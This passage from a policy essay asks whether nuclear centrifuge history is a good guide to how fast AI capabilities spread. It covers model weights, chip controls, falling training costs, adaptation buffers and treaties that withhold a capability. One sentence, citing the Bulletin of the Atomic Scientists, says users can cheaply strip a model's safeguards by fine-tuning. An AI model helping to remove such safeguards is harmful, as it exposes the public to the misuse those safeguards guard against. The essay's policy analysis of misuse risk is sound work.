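Critics of the nuclear analogy tend to focus on enriched uranium. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal" technology, write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that governments could partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because weapons depend on this one material, and they see no physical equivalent in AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues in economic terms that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that a group of suppliers can deny to everyone else.

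That is a fair description of the enriched uranium that governments already hold and guard. But centrifuges make more of it from natural uranium, which is much easier to get. Libya had plenty of natural uranium and still failed, and the comparison of twenty countries suggests that lack of skill and poor management held programmes back at least as much as shortages of materials did.

Weak demand mattered too, and Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* treats it as the main reason why only nine states have nuclear weapons.

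The claim that physical bottlenecks caused the delay is therefore the weakest step in the argument. If scarce skill and weak demand slowed the centrifuge instead, its timescale is still a poor guide to AI, which many well-run companies badly want. But the important question about AI then becomes how much skill a new user still needs.

### Drawings and weights

Khan's drawings were instructions for building a machine, and Pakistani scientists had to correct them before they could build it. A model's weights are the finished product. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without knowing how its developer trained it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and cites one of them for the point that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024),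 users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on data they choose.

A published training method is a closer match for the centrifuge drawings. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a large model is difficult engineering, and that a developer with plenty of chips may still end up with a weak model. Developers therefore still need tacit knowledge, although the people who download their models need much less of it.

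How much a copied model helps an attacker also depends on the kind of attack. An exploit is a computer program, so a model that writes one has made the weapon. A biological attack needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, as Kapoor and Narayanan note, so a model's advice would be closer to one of Khan's drawings. The centrifuge record shows that someone with a state's money and a complete set of instructions can still fail for years at the practical work, so it is a better guide to biological risks than to hacking.

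### Rotor steel and chips

Advanced chips look easier to control than rotor materials. The network that supplied Libya could use workshops and traders in 13 countries or territories, whereas a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's argument that inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones, if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. Other researchers in the review reply that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese manufacturers will probably catch up eventually, and export controls give a country only a window of time.

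Chips differ most from steel in how quickly the quantity required falls. In the model that Pilz and colleagues use, the performance p that a developer gets for an investment i is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Hardware improves the first function and better algorithms improve the second. From 2006 to 2021 the computation that a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022 the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in recognising images halved every nine months. Together these rates cut the cost of a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Actual prices agree: training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8 times a year. Both figures are old and concern image recognition, but they are close to the factor of three estimated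 for language models from GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks readers to imagine nuclear technology developing as AI has, with less and less uranium needed for a small bomb. Because ordinary soil contains a little uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of land. Controls would become more intrusive every year and work less well. She says that nuclear technology has fortunately not developed this way.

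However, the output of Urenco's centrifuges did grow by about 15% a year between the early 1970s and 2004. Toner's imaginary world therefore differs from the real one mostly in how fast centrifuges improve, though that difference is enormous.

### Cascades and computing power

A single centrifuge is useless for making a weapon, and Iran took about seven years to get from a working machine to a full cascade. A stolen AI model, by contrast, is useful as soon as the thief has one copy. If the harm requires only one success, such as finding a way into an important network, the thief doesn't need to run large numbers of copies together.

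Other uses require thousands of copies running at once, for which the thief needs a data centre. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows twelve months. Iran expanded from one cascade to 18 in 19 months. The two technologies are therefore most alike at the expansion stage, and a builder who cannot buy chips openly might well be slower than Iran was.

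Computing power also favours defenders. Pilz and colleagues note that a large company can run more copies of the same model than a criminal group can, and run them faster. A government that fails to keep a capability secret could still limit how much an attacker can use it.

### A few governments and millions of users

Khan had three known customers besides Pakistan, all of them governments. Other governments could threaten these customers, offer them something better, or watch the few traders who supplied them. Libya gave up its programme as part of a political bargain.

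Such methods work less well on a large population of users. If one user in a million would misuse a certain capability, the chance that a million users include at least one who would is about 63%. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that such limits also block useful applications along with harmful ones.

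Most individuals are far less capable than a state, which offsets some of the danger. Developers can also police the users of a closed model, but this gives private companies much of the responsibility that governments had for centrifuges. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules.

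### What survives of the analogy

Zaidi and Dafoe list many of these differences, although they use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They add that the accident risks of nuclear weapons are probably easier to manage than those of AI, and that the world saw what atomic bombs did to two cities before anyone negotiated about them. AI Frontiers concludes that governments should drop the nuclear model and learn from bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, that set standards for widely used technologies.

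Hatz defends the comparison, arguing that it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, because the differences between the technologies show policymakers what to avoid. Hatz adds that the history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, and shows that governments have seriously considered ideas as radical as giving up a monopoly.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify using the centrifuge timescale to predict how fast AI will spread. A baseline, unlike a warning, has to come from a similar case. The centrifuge is similar to AI only in some cases, chiefly those where a user must still do difficult practical work or obtain equipment on a large scale.

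### A short lag and a long wait

A uranium weapon needs roughly the same material today as it did in 1945, so even the mediocre centrifuge Khan sold was good enough. AI has no single such threshold. AI Frontiers describes the strategic value of nuclear weapons as binary, since a state either has them or does not, and the strategic value of AI as continuous.

Toner therefore separates two aims that people often confuse. A government with a "frontier target" cares about the most capable models at any given time, perhaps because it wants to stay ahead of a rival. One with a "fixed-capability target" cares about whether models can do a particular thing, such as help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier can stay limited to a few developers for years because it keeps moving and getting more expensive to reach, but a fixed capability becomes cheaper every year after someone first achieves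 it.

Pilz and colleagues describe the same process as two effects, an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less over time, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance. Smaller developers reach the leaders' earlier performance while the leaders improve further. The leaders lose this advantage only if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did in handwritten digit recognition, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

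A short lag is also compatible with a long wait for a dangerous capability. The wait from today is

W = F + L

where F is the time until the leading developer reaches the capability and L is the lag before others do. If a leading laboratory is four years away from some ability and open-weight models are six months behind, the wait is four and a half years. Withholding the model can affect only the last six months of it. The other four years are useful only to people who foresee the danger.

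The wait also depends on the budget of whoever is waiting. The table applies the report's earlier formula for falling costs to three budgets, assuming that a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears and that nobody releases or leaks a model that has it.

| Developer's budget | Wait if costs fall threefold a year | Wait if costs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 8 months | 4 months |
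| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 4 years |

A rival company is months behind and an individual is years behind, although costs fall at the same rate for both. But if the rival publishes its weights, the individual no longer has to train a model, and the wait shrinks from eight years to eight months. The long waits in the table hold only if every developer with a large budget keeps its model private. Most centrifuge owners kept their technology to themselves, and Khan's network was the main exception. In AI, several well-funded companies publish their weights as a business practice.

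An average lag can also mislead because a particular ability can appear suddenly once performance passes some level, even if performance itself improves smoothly. An open-weight model that is six months behind on average may completely lack a dangerous skill that its successor may fully have.

### Nonproliferation or adaptation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for nonproliferation in 2025. By Toner's account, they want governments to track advanced chips, developers to secure the weights of models that could cause a catastrophe, and technical safeguards to stop models from helping attackers. These measures are aimed at terrorists and other malicious groups. For rival great powers, the three propose deterrence, in which each state could sabotage another's attempt to dominate through AI.

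Their case is stronger than the short lags make it look. The people they worry about mostly have small budgets, and the table suggests that they might have to wait years if the large developers all withheld their models. A single successful attack could also kill a great many people, so even a modest delay might justify large sacrifices. Toner accepts that catastrophic misuse is a real danger and that society is not ready for it.

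She objects to making nonproliferation the permanent goal, because keeping a given capability from everyone would require watching more and more people as it became cheaper. She would treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use that time to strengthen the computer security of power and water companies, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. She supports limited delays, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private, and wants better forecasts so that defenders can start preparing earlier. Pilz and colleagues had already called this interval the "critical period" and urged developers to tell governments what their models can do.

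Adaptation can fail too. Toner warns that progress might be too fast, or that someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case, the buffer would end before anyone knew it had started. Pilz and colleagues add that some capabilities, most likely in biology, may favour the attacker so heavily that even a better model cannot defend against them. They think governments may have to restrict development of these capabilities, or access to them, early.

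Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation could gain a few months at most and would leave society exposed when it failed. They prefer to invest in resilience, though they concede that restricting access may help in the short run and that American governments have been bad at the patient work resilience requires.

The centrifuge record supports their worry about governments. Europe had 15 years between the secrecy agreement of 1960 and Khan's departure, and governments wasted much of that time. They are likely to have far less time with AI.

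Toner's position is most convincing for hacking, where defenders can use the same models as attackers and can fix many weaknesses in a few months. It is less convincing for biology, because vaccines and laboratory controls take longer than the measured lags. Her disagreement with nonproliferation advocates may also be smaller than it appears, since she finds that many of them, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two.

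### Benefits without the danger

American planners faced the problem of separability in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the State Department commissioned, proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Countries could run their own power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured", or mixed with other isotopes to make it useless for bombs. Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

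Denaturing never separated the benefit from the danger as its supporters hoped. The report conceded that a country with enough skill could remove the added isotopes, and called this an example of "the need for constant reconsideration of the dividing line" between safe and dangerous activities. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a technology is easier to control when the separation between its productive and dangerous uses is clean, verifiable and lasting.

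Selling enriched uranium without sharing the centrifuge technology has worked better. Urenco's customers get fuel for their reactors but can't learn from it how to enrich more. A company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights is doing something similar. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a public-private body to widen access to advanced AI, and compares it with the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel.

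The separation is less complete for AI because rivals can use a model's answers to train their own models, a method called distillation. It also ends when anyone else publishes an equally capable model, which the first company cannot prevent, so for a given capability it lasts only as long as the lag between the two models.

### An agreement that withholds one capability

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could try to share AI's benefits across borders. Clare, Manning and Dennis summarise the options as sharing resources, access or profits. The example here involves sharing access.

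Suppose that an American company trains a model that can build complete exploits. The United States offers partner countries access to the model for medicine, engineering and everything else, while the company blocks the exploits. In return the partners promise not to develop or release a model with that ability. The agreement keeps its purpose until somebody outside it publishes such a model. If L is the lag and N is the time needed to bring the agreement into force, its useful life is

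U = L − N

A possible value for N is 16 months, the time the Treaty of Almelo took to enter into force after it was signed, not counting the negotiations. The table compares that with a standing agreement that the parties could extend to a new capability within two months. The last column shows the cost of training the model when the lag ends, assuming it cost $100 million at first and costs fell by two-thirds each year.

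| Lag | Useful life of a new treaty | Useful life under a standing agreement | Training cost when the lag ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 10 months | $33 million |
| 5 years | 3 years 8 months | 4 years 10 months | About $410,000 |
| 15 years | 13 years 8 months | 14 years 10 months | About $7 |

With a lag of one year, a new treaty would come into force four months after the capability had become public. Researchers have measured shorter lags, of two to ten months, for open-weight models. A standing agreement would help for ten months, but the partners would have little reason to promise much for something they could soon download. Finke, who studies how agreements to limit AI training should end, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. That is shorter than the notice in about 70% of the 86 treaties in a study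 he cites, but it is still 40% of the time the agreement would be useful.

A lag of five years would leave time for a fixed term, a review and a serious programme to repair vulnerable software. A small company that has to train its own model could plausibly wait that long, but the public as a whole plausibly would only if all the well-funded developers, including those in China, agreed to withhold their models.

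A lag of 15 years would match the slower centrifuge programmes. The training cost of $7 should not be taken literally, since no trend is certain to continue for so long, but it shows that such a lag would require costs to stop falling or governments to control chips and weights far more tightly than they do now. The partners also might not wait 15 years, which is about seven times as long as Kemp's average programme needed. European governments developed their own centrifuges partly because they feared depending on American fuel. Hatz cites a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

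The agreement could last longer if it were not tied to one capability. The parties could withhold whatever abilities the leading models had gained in the past few months and release each one to partners once it was available elsewhere. Such an agreement would have a frontier target, in Toner's terms, and could continue as long as its members stayed ahead.

An agreement to withhold AI models would also need a plan for when it failed. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading the new authority's plants among many countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. Members of an AI agreement could use each delay to help their partners repair the weaknesses that the withheld model had found, before a published model let everyone else find them.
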